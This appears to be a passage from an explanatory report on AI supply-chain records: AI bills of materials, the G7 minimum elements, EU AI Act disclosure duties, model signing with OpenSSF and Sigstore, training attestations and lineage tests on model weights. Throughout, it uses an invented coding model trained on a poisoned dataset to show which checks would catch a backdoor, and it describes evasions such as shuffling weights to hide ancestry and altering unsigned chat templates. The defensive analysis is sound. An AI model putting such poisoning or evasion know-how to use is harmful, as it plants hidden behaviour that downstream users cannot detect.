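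A more detailed record quickly becomes unwieldy. A list of hashes for a billion web pages, at 32 bytes each, would take up 32 gigabytes, more than twice the size of a 7B model's weights. It would also be hard to use, because a recipient who visited the same addresses would often find that the pages had changed or disappeared, and copyright or privacy law may prevent the maker from sharing its stored copies.

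Rajbahadur and colleagues found the same problem in other systems. They estimate that a comprehensive record for a self-driving car could take up several gigabytes, which would make it impractical to produce and maintain. Sometimes the information no longer exists or never did. Even for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, standard image datasets that researchers have used for well over a decade, the sources are not fully disclosed.

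The bank's search would therefore work much better for CodeHelper's fine-tuning data than for Base-7B's original training data. If the bank learned that a website had been poisoned, it would have to suspect every model whose training data is recorded as "web texts".

### How the SPDX profiles were developed and tested

These difficulties influenced the design of SPDX's profiles. A working group began meeting in 2021 and had held 82 meetings with 92 participants by May 2024, though only 20 people attended more than six. It considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. In early drafts, the group tried to record every detail of an AI system. Practitioners objected that their companies did not have the information, so the group decided to favour fields that people could realistically fill in. For example, it provided one field for biases that somebody has already documented, instead of asking for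 every form of bias.

Rajbahadur and colleagues, several of whom helped write the profiles, evaluated them in four ways, starting with whether they could represent the information that regulations require. The EU's AI Act requires providers to register high-risk systems in a database, and the profiles could represent 13 of the 14 kinds of information needed, all except the relationship between a system and the parties involved in testing it. The profiles could also represent everything the team looked for in American and European rules on medical devices, partly because those rules call for summaries and descriptions, which fit into general text fields but are hard for a program to use.

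The team then collected 46 requirements from eight studies on compliance, open-source risk and supply chains, and found a field for each. It had also interviewed ten practitioners before the release without showing them the proposed fields, so the draft could not influence their answers. The profiles covered everything the practitioners asked for except configuration and deployment details, which the group postponed to version 3.1. One interviewee, an engineer at a startup, admitted that documentation usually came last there and reported spending a lot of time explaining things to colleagues as a result.

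The fourth evaluation took place at a large multinational software company from June to September 2024. The fields covered everything on the company's ethics and legal checklists.

These are good results for the format, but they concern whether it has fields for the right information. Only the trial at the company touched on how much of that information someone could obtain for a model made by strangers.

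### Filling in the record automatically

In that trial, programs that queried services such as Hugging Face's and read web pages filled in 40% of the fields for third-party models. This saves useful work, but a person still has to complete the other 60% or leave it blank. Programs can easily copy a model's name, licence and download address, but they cannot list its training data if nobody has published that information.

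The trial also tested generating a model card from an AI BOM, and found that the BOM could supply 60% of the card's fields. A company that keeps good records can therefore save some work on its model cards, but someone who downloads a model usually has to start from the card and build the BOM from it.

Those cards are often incomplete. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite earlier studies that found more than 60% of the models and 70% of the datasets on Hugging Face lack a complete card. Fine-tuned models also tend to have shorter cards than their base models, so a generator has the least information to work with for the models with the longest histories. These studies measure whether each section of a card has content, not whether that content is true.

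A BOM generated from a model card repeats the card's errors. If CodeHelper's card omits BugFixes, the BOM will too, and it may look more authoritative than the card because it is in a standard format. One remedy is to compare several sources. Bennet describes a tool, available as a demonstration, that gathers information from source code, user guides, Hugging Face and GitHub, builds AI and dataset BOMs, and reports conflicts, for instance over licences. This should catch a card that contradicts the repository's licence file, but it would miss a dataset that every source omits.

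Generating the record during training would avoid some of these gaps. The training program could record the hash of each file as it opens it, so the record wouldn't rely on somebody's memory months later. Rajbahadur and colleagues want future versions of SPDX to work this way, with tools that take the main fields directly from the development process. The recipient would still have to trust whoever ran the program.

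### TAIBOM and signed links

*TAIBOM* (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, proposes a record that is harder to alter. Every important part of the supply chain has an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the part and refers to the parts it came from. The project has UK government funding and has published a set of tools.

For CodeHelper, the chain would start with the two datasets, each with a signed entry that records its hash, source, licence and time of access. Another entry groups them into the package used for training. The company also signs the training code. The entry for the trained system refers to the data package and the code, and the resulting weights get their own signed hash. The entry for the running system refers to the weights, the configuration and the inference code. A user who has all the files can recompute the hashes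 and follow the references from the running system back to the data.

If somebody swaps the adapter after publication, its hash no longer matches the signed one. The same happens if somebody edits BugFixes between the company's signature and a later training run. If researchers find a vulnerability in a library that the training code used, the company can also use the chain to trace which models that code produced.

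Safronov and colleagues list detecting data poisoning among TAIBOM's uses, but it can detect only changes made after the data was signed. Revision 5 of BugFixes already contained the planted examples when the company downloaded it, so the company would have hashed and signed the poisoned dataset, and every later check would pass. Similarly, a signature on the statement that CodeHelper learned from two datasets would show who made the statement, but it would not rule out a third dataset. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" does not mean secure and that their scheme assumes trustworthy dataset providers and signers.

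The October 2025 workshop paper on TAIBOM overstates how much it differs from its competitors. The paper says that SPDX treats datasets as generic files and cannot distinguish training data from test data, but SPDX added a Dataset profile and separate relationships for the two in April 2024. The paper also says that CycloneDX has no explicit model of the training process, but its "formulation" object can describe that process task by task. Both formats can include hashes, but TAIBOM builds hashes and signatures into every link instead of leaving them to the maker. The paper compares features and does not measure how well TAIBOM works in practice.

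Very large datasets are difficult to sign, so Safronov and colleagues suggest hashing only a sample. This would detect widespread damage but is a poor defence against poisoning, which may need only a few altered examples. Suppose an attacker changes 10 blocks in a dataset of a million blocks, and the signed hashes cover a random 1%. The chance that the sample misses all 10 is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

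TAIBOM does not yet have a way to withdraw an attestation. When someone discovers that BugFixes was poisoned, the signatures on the dataset, on CodeHelper and on copies of it all remain valid. Somebody has to tell every recipient to stop relying on them, and Safronov and colleagues leave how to do this to future work.

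## Requiring bills of materials: the G7 minimum elements

SPDX and CycloneDX let a model's maker record its training data but don't require it. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 published a list of what they think an AI BOM should contain. The list is voluntary, but EU law already requires some of the same information, and some policy experts want governments to require AI BOMs from their suppliers.

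### Who issued the list, and when

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) wrote the list between August 2025 and February 2026, with Italy and Germany leading the work. Seven agencies published it in collaboration with the European Commission: Germany's BSI, Italy's ACN, France's ANSSI, Canada's CSE, America's CISA, Britain's NCSC and Japan's NCO. The text says that its elements are "not mandatory" and "do not create requirements, standards, or legislation".

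The G7's AI list came out on 12 May 2026, and the French agency announced it the next day in ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Some secondary accounts date the list to August 2025, apparently because they confuse it with a draft list of minimum elements for ordinary software that CISA released for public comment that month. The final version of that draft, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), came out on 29 July 2026 and also dates the G7's list to May 2026.

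### The seven clusters

The list has 50 elements in seven groups, which the agencies call clusters. The table gives one example from each cluster for CodeHelper, the invented coding model.

| Cluster | Elements | What it describes | Example entry for CodeHelper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself | Generation context: after build |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system | Data flow: prompts go from the editor to a local model, with no outside services |
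| Models | 13 | Each model in the system | Description: adapter fine-tuned from Base-7B |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Data used at any stage | Identifier: web address of BugFixes, revision 5 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run it | Software: name and version of the inference library |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures and known flaws | Security controls: filter on training examples |
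| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security and operating measurements | Operational performance: average response time |

These elements are in addition to those for ordinary software. If every maker filled them in, the bank looking for models trained on BugFixes could find them much more easily, because each dataset would have an identifier and a hash, and the maker could note in its description whether it was used for training or evaluation.

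The minimum elements cover a model's ancestry in less detail. The Models cluster has no separate element for the base model, which belongs in the model description along with the model's capabilities and limitations. One maker might therefore give an exact revision, while another might write "based on a popular open model". The Metadata cluster does include an element for dependencies, which can record that one component derives from another.

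If a record's author doesn't know a model's version or can't access the file to compute its hash, the G7 list says to mark the entry as unknown. CISA's stricter list for ordinary software asks authors to state whether they don't know the missing information or are withholding it, and says buyers may treat a record as incomplete if the author withholds essential data.

The G7 group also considered an element describing how much an AI system can decide on its own, which would help a company estimate the damage a compromised system could do. The group left the element out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through their safety rules.

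### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act does not mention AI BOMs, but it requires several records that overlap with them. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The table shows the current dates.

| Record | Who must produce it | Who can see it | Applies from |
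|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose models | Everyone | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Technical documentation of a model | Providers of general-purpose models, except many open ones | EU and national regulators, on request | 2 August 2025 |
| Information for companies that build on a model | Providers of general-purpose models, except many open ones | Those companies | 2 August 2025 |
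| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Providers of high-risk systems | Regulators and certifying bodies | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do a wide range of tasks. Their technical documentation is the closest of these records to an AI BOM. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, an unofficial copy of part of the Act, the documentation includes the model's architecture, size and licence, how the provider trained it, where the data came from, how many data points there were and how the provider looked for unsuitable sources. Annex XI doesn't require hashes of the datasets or weights. Regulators must keep any documentation they receive confidential, so a bank could not use it to trace a poisoned dataset.

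The public gets only the summary, which must list all large public datasets, describe private, user and synthetic data, name the provider's web crawlers and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and allowed less detail for some sources to protect trade secrets. The summary is not much use against poisoning, since an attacker's website could easily be among the unlisted domains.

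Enforcement of the summary requirement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the training content itself. The Commission can still act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of independent experts.

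The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts providers of open models from writing technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model. The exemption applies if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. It does not cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Exempt providers must still publish the public summary, so it is the only one of these records that the law requires for many of the models people download from a hub.

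A fine-tuner may not have to write even that. Only some modifications make a fine-tuner a provider under the Act, and a small adapter like CodeHelper's probably would not. Fine-tuners who do become providers must summarise the data they added and refer to the original model and its summary.

The rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 to AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The documentation must cover the system's software components, training datasets and data provenance, as Friedman and Leiserson (2026) note in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard,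 on quality management.

### US procurement

When Friedman and Leiserson wrote in June 2026, US federal contractors had no general duty to supply an AI BOM, though some programmes had similar requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) says that companies interested in Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defence system, will need bills of materials documenting individual components throughout the supply chain. These go to the government as the customer, not to the public.

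Another precedent is a 2022 law that requires contractors to certify that they do not use semiconductor products from three named Chinese companies. The law does not prescribe any particular record, but a contractor can only certify this honestly if it knows what is in its products.

### The case for a mandate

Friedman and Leiserson want governments to require AI BOMs eventually. Friedman led US government work on SBOMs for years, so he is an advocate of the general idea. The two argue that sellers know far more than buyers about where a model's parts came from, and that disclosure would give sellers a reason to avoid badly sourced data. When somebody finds a compromised dataset or library, buyers could also check at once whether it affects them.

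They do not think governments should simply mandate the G7 list. They argue that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum, and that entries such as "security controls" are so open-ended that two companies might fill them in differently. They also criticise the G7 for drawing up the list without the kind of open process that produced the original SBOM elements in 2021, which involved software companies and independent researchers.

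Their memo describes two ways to get AI BOMs adopted. On the supply side, developers, buyers, researchers and officials would agree on a short list of elements that makers can realistically provide. The memo suggests 21 fields to consider, with a model's lineage as a separate field. On the demand side, governments and other customers would begin by requiring suppliers to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it, without prescribing a format. The payment card industry already requires an inventory of third-party software components.

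Friedman and Leiserson think a standard or a purchasing rule could fail without the other. Talks about a standard may drag on if nobody is waiting for the result, while a vague purchasing rule would leave customers relying on suppliers' assurances. If every customer demanded its own kind of AI BOM, suppliers would have to present the same data in many ways and would probably fight the requirement. The memo therefore proposes both. Its model legislation gives an official 540 days to settle the minimum elements and another 180 days to make AI BOMs a condition of new contracts.

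### The case against

One objection is that a mandate would force companies to reveal trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson concede that many of the largest commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the most widely used models would often have the least complete records. They would keep the fields and have suppliers mark any gaps, hoping that pressure from customers would eventually change the norm of secrecy. This protects trade secrets, but a buyer still could not trace a poisoned dataset that the record omits.

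Another objection is the compliance burden. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus only bought time. Her criticism is of the Act as a whole rather than AI BOMs, but a compulsory AI BOM would add to the same paperwork. *AIBOM Fields Explained*, by Redwerk, a software company that sells help with these records, estimates that ordinary tools can produce 27 of the G7's 50 elements and that people must write the other 23. The split is rough because Redwerk counted whole clusters as either automatic or manual, and its own list of entries that need a person includes some from the automatic clusters.

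Some critics doubt that the entries would mean much, since buyers can't verify many of them. Redwerk quotes the technology analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia: "Minimum elements create visibility. They do not create assurance." Friedman and Leiserson reply that if a contract includes an AI BOM and the product turns out to differ from it, the supplier may have breached the contract. They add that US law also punishes false claims to the government.

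That is a good answer for a defence contractor with assets and a reputation to lose, but not for an anonymous Hugging Face account, which signs no contract. At most, a contractor held responsible for its models might become more careful about which strangers' work it downloads. The threat of a lawsuit also deters only lies that somebody is likely to discover, and a dataset left out of a bill of materials can stay hidden indefinitely.

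Finally, buyers may collect AI BOMs and never use them. The G7 group itself says that a record is not enough unless it is connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Friedman and Leiserson accept that AI BOMs alone do little for a customer's security, and want a working group to develop uses for them alongside the requirements. Until buyers have software that can search the records, a mandate would impose most of its costs without much benefit.

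A mandate limited to hashes, exact identifiers and the name of the base model would avoid some of these problems. These items are easy to record, and a buyer can check the hashes without the maker's help. The case for requiring a full description of the training data is weaker, because the description takes more work to produce, can involve trade secrets and is much harder to verify.

### Adoption so far

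There is little public evidence that named developers have adopted AI BOMs. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep them internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements, but they don't name the contractors. The 2024 trial of the SPDX profiles took place at a company that the researchers did not identify. Redwerk reports that buyers now put the G7's elements into security questionnaires and contracts, but it names no buyers and stands to benefit from the demand.

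The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash needed some kind of inventory to produce that figure, though not necessarily an AI BOM, and the count excludes model families that cost less.

### Judging a model by its country of origin

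The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) published the investigation's final report on 20 November under their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. An AI BOM is meant to help a buyer assess any model, whoever made it, but the chairmen treat a model's Chinese origin as a reason for concern in itself. They compare Chinese models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense.

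Their evidence comes from hearings, classified briefings, agency advisories and information from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the US, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system.

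These cases show that American companies rely on Chinese models, but not that anyone has tampered with one. The committees acknowledge that running the models in the US greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, which weakens the comparison with Huawei. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That worry is reasonable, but a backdoor planted by an American fine-tuner would be just as hard to find.

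The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Other recommendations come under headings such as "Know What Is Running" and "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses". In August, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times had already quoted industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

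A ban would work only if contractors could tell which models are Chinese. The report finds that much of the use of these models is hard to track, partly because they are free to download. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, so records of their spending on suppliers would not have shown that they used the models.

Suppose an American company fine-tunes Qwen and publishes the result as AcmeCoder, an invented name. If AcmeCoder's SPDX or CycloneDX record is accurate and complete, a contractor can find Qwen listed as an ancestor in seconds. The G7 list has no field for a model's country, so someone would still have to know that Qwen comes from Alibaba, a Chinese company. As in the bank's search, one missing record along the way would keep the contractor from tracing AcmeCoder back to Qwen.

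If the publisher leaves Qwen out, the contractor can't detect the omission from the record or from a hash of the retrained weights. The configuration file may still name Qwen's architecture, and the tokenizer may be identical to Qwen's, which would expose a careless publisher. But a publisher can edit the architecture name, and an unrelated model can use the same architecture and tokenizer. The contractor would need a lineage test on the weights.

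It is also not always clear which models should count as Chinese. In 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama models from Meta, an American company, on text generated by DeepSeek's own R1 model. A model can also be trained on answers from Qwen, a Chinese model, without containing any of Qwen's weights, so comparing weights might not reveal the connection.

A ban could make the records less complete. Companies that build on Qwen currently have little reason to hide it, and many name it on their model cards. If naming Qwen meant losing federal contracts, some publishers would stop, and everyone who uses the records to trace poisoned data would lose that information.

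## Signing a model and recording how it was built: OpenSSF Model Signing

A contractor who reads AcmeCoder's record has to trust whoever wrote it. A digital signature can at least show who that was and whether anyone has altered the model since. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard way to sign models, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work and released version 1.0 of the software in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that, without signatures, hubs give no indication that an uploaded model matches the one that came out of training.

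### From files to signature

Suppose the company behind CodeHelper signs its model before uploading it. The signing program works in four steps:

1. It computes a hash of every file, including the adapter, the tokenizer and the chat template. For very large models it can hash several parts of a file at once.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest with a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
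3. It signs the manifest with a secret key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in one small file, which the company publishes next to the model.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers all of a model's files. If a company signed each file separately, an attacker could combine an old chat template with a new adapter, and both signatures would still be valid. The signature is stored in its own file, so the method works with any model format and leaves the weights unchanged.

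To verify the model, the recipient's program checks the signature on the manifest and confirms that the recipient trusts the signer. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends verifying the model right after download and ideally again just before loading it, because somebody could change the files in between.

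The signature protects only the files in the manifest. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole package and often add or edit templates and configuration files after signing the weights. An attacker could then change the chat template without invalidating the signature on the weights. Two of the malicious GGUF models found in November 2026 had chat templates that had been changed.

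### Keys, identities and the public log

A publisher who signs with an ordinary key has to keep it secret for years, because anyone who steals it can sign malware in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing service that OMS supports, avoids this by using each key only briefly. The CodeHelper engineer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which confirms the engineer's email address. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this address to a new key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. An automated training job can sign the same way, using its own identity.

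Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log. The log entry shows that the engineer signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still verify the model years after the certificate expires. The company can watch the log for signatures made in its name without permission. This would expose an intruder who had taken over the engineer's account, but only after the intruder had signed something.

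Publishers who don't want to use Sigstore can sign with company certificates, plain key pairs or keys stored in a hardware device. Recipients then need a reliable way to get the right public key. In *Best practices for signature verifcation* (2026), Simon Josefsson, a developer of security software, compares newer signing tools with PGP, an older system, and argues that the newer ones have largely given up on this problem. The problem appears in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, which tells users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate from the same online catalogue. An intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace all three.

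### An altered file and a signed backdoor

Suppose an attacker breaks into a mirror that distributes CodeHelper and changes one number in the adapter. The adapter's hash no longer matches the manifest, so verification fails. If the attacker also puts the new hash in the manifest, the signature on the manifest becomes invalid. The attacker can sign the new manifest with a different key, but the recipient's program accepts only signatures made under the company's identity. A recipient who doesn't know which identity to expect has no protection against this last attack.

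Now suppose nobody alters the files, but the company trained CodeHelper on the poisoned revision of BugFixes. The adapter already contains the backdoor when the company signs it, so every hash matches, the signer is the one the recipient expected, and verification succeeds. Verification would also succeed if the mirror offered last year's signed version as the latest, and the recipient would have to check the version separately to notice.

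CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It suggests responding to a false claim by trusting the signer less in future, but this will not deter an anonymous fine-tuner who can open a new account.

### Recording the training run

Attackers can also tamper with a product before its maker signs it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into the company's software during the build, and SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers. The intruders did not need the signing key, although CoSAI cites the case as an example of leaked keys.

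SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording how a program was built and protecting that record. It uses the attestation format of in-toto, a system for checking that the expected people carried out each step of a process in the right order. Each attestation identifies its subject by hash. OMS also uses the in-toto format for its manifest.

The attestation for CodeHelper would name the adapter as its subject, identify the service that ran the training, and list the inputs: an exact revision of Base-7B, the two datasets and the training script. The demonstration project *SLSA for Models* produced such records for training jobs on GitHub and Google Cloud.

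SLSA's *Build* page defines three levels of protection. At level 1, the build record only has to exist, which helps with honest mistakes. At level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened platform that also protects the build while it runs. SignPath, a code-signing company, explains that a level 3 build must not be able to reach the platform's signing key or interfere with a concurrent build.

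Users therefore shift part of their trust from the fine-tuner to the training platform. They rely on it to run the script it was given, record the inputs accurately and guard its key. Even an honest platform can produce an incomplete record, because SLSA calls for listing resolved inputs only "if known". For example, the platform might not list a third dataset that the script downloads halfway through training.

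### What hardware attestation adds

Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program so that even the machine's owner cannot easily read or alter its memory. These processors can also sign a measurement of the software that is running. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses such an environment to record training. Its program hashes all the inputs and outputs of a training job, runs the job inside the environment and signs the record with a key generated there. As in TAIBOM, each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs.

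A user who checks such a record no longer has to trust the cloud company's account of what it ran. If the training script is public, the user can confirm that it loads only Exercises and BugFixes, and the hardware's signature shows that this script produced the adapter. Together, these checks would largely rule out a secret third dataset, which neither a bill of materials nor an ordinary signature can do, but they would not reveal the planted examples in BugFixes.

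Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT (a small language model from 2018) and a model that ranks search results. Atlas slowed training by less than 8%. The researchers call these tests preliminary, and all three work for Intel, which makes the processors. The protection was incomplete for graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models. Users still have to trust the chip's design, the operator of the log and whoever checks the records. Atlas is not designed to stop physical attacks on the hardware or attacks that infer secrets from its timing or power use.

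### CoSAI's three levels

CoSAI suggests that companies adopt these measures in stages. The table applies its three levels to CodeHelper.

| Level | What the company signs | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files | The files are the ones the company released |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links to the signed components it used | The adapter came from a particular signed release of Base-7B |
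| 3. Structured attestations and policy | Details of training, test results and compliance | The model meets the user's own rules, such as a ban on certain datasets |

At the third level, a bank's software could automatically refuse any model without an approved training record. The bank can apply simpler rules, such as a ban on pickle files, at any level. When CoSAI approved the paper in September 2025, the OMS software could sign a model's files, but signed training records were planned for future releases.

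The second and third levels also depend on upstream suppliers. If Base-7B's publisher signs nothing, CodeHelper's chain stops there, however careful CodeHelper's maker is. CoSAI expects companies to deal with suppliers at different levels for some time and advises them to verify whatever part of the chain exists.

### Testing ancestry from the weights

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier study that found more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed. A lineage test can identify some of the missing parents, or check a claimed ancestry, without the maker's help.

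*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents the test with the clearest statistical basis. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit has its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, because shuffling them consistently leaves the model's answers unchanged. If two models started from different random weights, there is no reason for unit 57 in one to resemble unit 57 in the other. Fine-tuning changes the units slightly but keeps them in the same order.

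The test pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best match overall. If π(i) is the partner of unit i and there are h units, the test calculates a rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

When every unit matches the one in the same position, the sum is zero and r is 1. For unrelated models, r is close to 0. A layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 of these units, so r for unrelated models would fall within about 0.02 of zero 95% of the time. The test converts r into a p-value, the probability of getting an r at least this high from unrelated models, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

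Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models was Llemma, which was made by training Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

Someone can hide a model's ancestry from this test by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that pairs the two models' units twice, each time using a different set of internal signals. The two sets have to be shuffled together, so if the models are related, both pairings show the same shuffle. This test still recognised a Llama 2 fine-tune when the researchers replaced any one of its 32 feed-forward blocks with a new one trained to imitate it. It also works on models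 of different sizes, and identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Unlike the first test's p-values, however, its p-values are not mathematically exact.

Such a test could show that AcmeCoder's weights share an origin with Qwen's, but not whether AcmeCoder came directly from Qwen or from another Qwen fine-tune, because neither version of the test distinguishes a parent from a sibling. Both versions also classify a model trained only on Qwen's answers as unrelated to Qwen.

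### Quantised copies, merges and disputed cases

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, makes lineage testing fast enough for everyday use. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7B model instead of the full 15 gigabytes and compares these samples with 37 base models. In a test on 13 derived models with documented parents, it ranked the right parent first every time. It raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the result as "no errors at this scale", and with so few cases the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

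The tool can compare some quantised models with the originals by converting the sampled numbers back to higher precision. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. At 4-bit precision, the tool can't distinguish a quantised copy of a base model from a quantised light fine-tune. It would identify Base-7B as the source of a 4-bit CodeHelper but might not detect the fine-tuning in between.

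For a merged model, modelDNA can estimate how much each parent contributed. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the samples from the possible parents and y is the sample from the merged model, it looks for the shares that best fit

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

The maker of Monarch-7B published the model's recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three models. The tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It still did not classify Monarch as a merge, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method added too much noise. The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and leaving one out can make the estimated shares misleading.

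modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Like the other weight tests, it misses models trained only on another model's answers, and a determined adversary may be able to disguise the weights.

In July 2025 an anonymous group compared how widely the weights vary from layer to layer in Huawei's Pangu model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. It reported a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models usually scored 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied copying Qwen. This variation may reflect how a company trains its models as well as whether it copied one, so a high correlation could lead to a false accusation.

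In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) use a closely related measurement to detect that kind of similarity. They take the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each layer, then compare how this value changes from layer to layer in the two models. Models of different sizes from the same series, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, tend to have similar patterns. Across more than 110 pairs, this measure distinguished between unrelated models, models from the same series and models with a common base more clearly than three earlier methods did. It could help the contractor recognise a model from Alibaba that shares no weights with a known Qwen model, but a high score does not prove copying.

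### Testing ancestry from the outputs

Outsiders can't examine the weights of a model offered only as an online service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only the model's outputs. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often both give the same next token. The tester then compares the suspect with several unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control, the tester concludes that one derives from the other.

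The test was run on two collections totaling more than 600 models, with 3,000 prompts per model. It found 80–90% of the real relationships, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were correct. Using more prompts helped it find more relationships but also produced more false ones, because it began to pick up similarities between models with no common ancestor. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls on the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were correct. The largest models had 4 billion parameters, and nobody tried to evade the test.

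### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it marks them with a "Signed" badge. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. Sigstore is used much more for ordinary software than for models. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports 46 million signatures in the 13 months after Sigstore's public release in 2021, and the main package collections for Python, Java and JavaScript have adopted Sigstore.

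Individual developers sign much less often when they have to do it themselves. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined about 400,000 code changes that people had uploaded themselves and found correct signatures on 9.65%. If fine-tuners behave similarly, most will leave their models unsigned unless the training software or the hub signs them automatically. Sigstore designed its tool so that either can do this.

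### Where the chain breaks

Signing doesn't prevent the problems that arise when a model's maker changes its account name or signing address. Suppose the company behind CodeHelper renames its hub account, and the hub lets a stranger register the old name. Anyone who follows an old link now gets the stranger's model. A program that checks for the company's signature will reject it, but a user who relies on the account name won't notice the change. If the company instead changes the email address it signs with, programs that require the old address will reject genuine releases, and some users may respond by turning the check off.

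CodeHelper's signature also cannot verify a 4-bit copy, because the weight files are different. Whoever makes the copy is supposed to sign it and refer to the original's signature, but that second signature shows only who made the copy. A merged model has the same problem with each of its parents, and one unsigned parent leaves a gap in the chain of signatures. Lineage tests can identify some of these links between models, but cannot show that a copy has no added backdoors.

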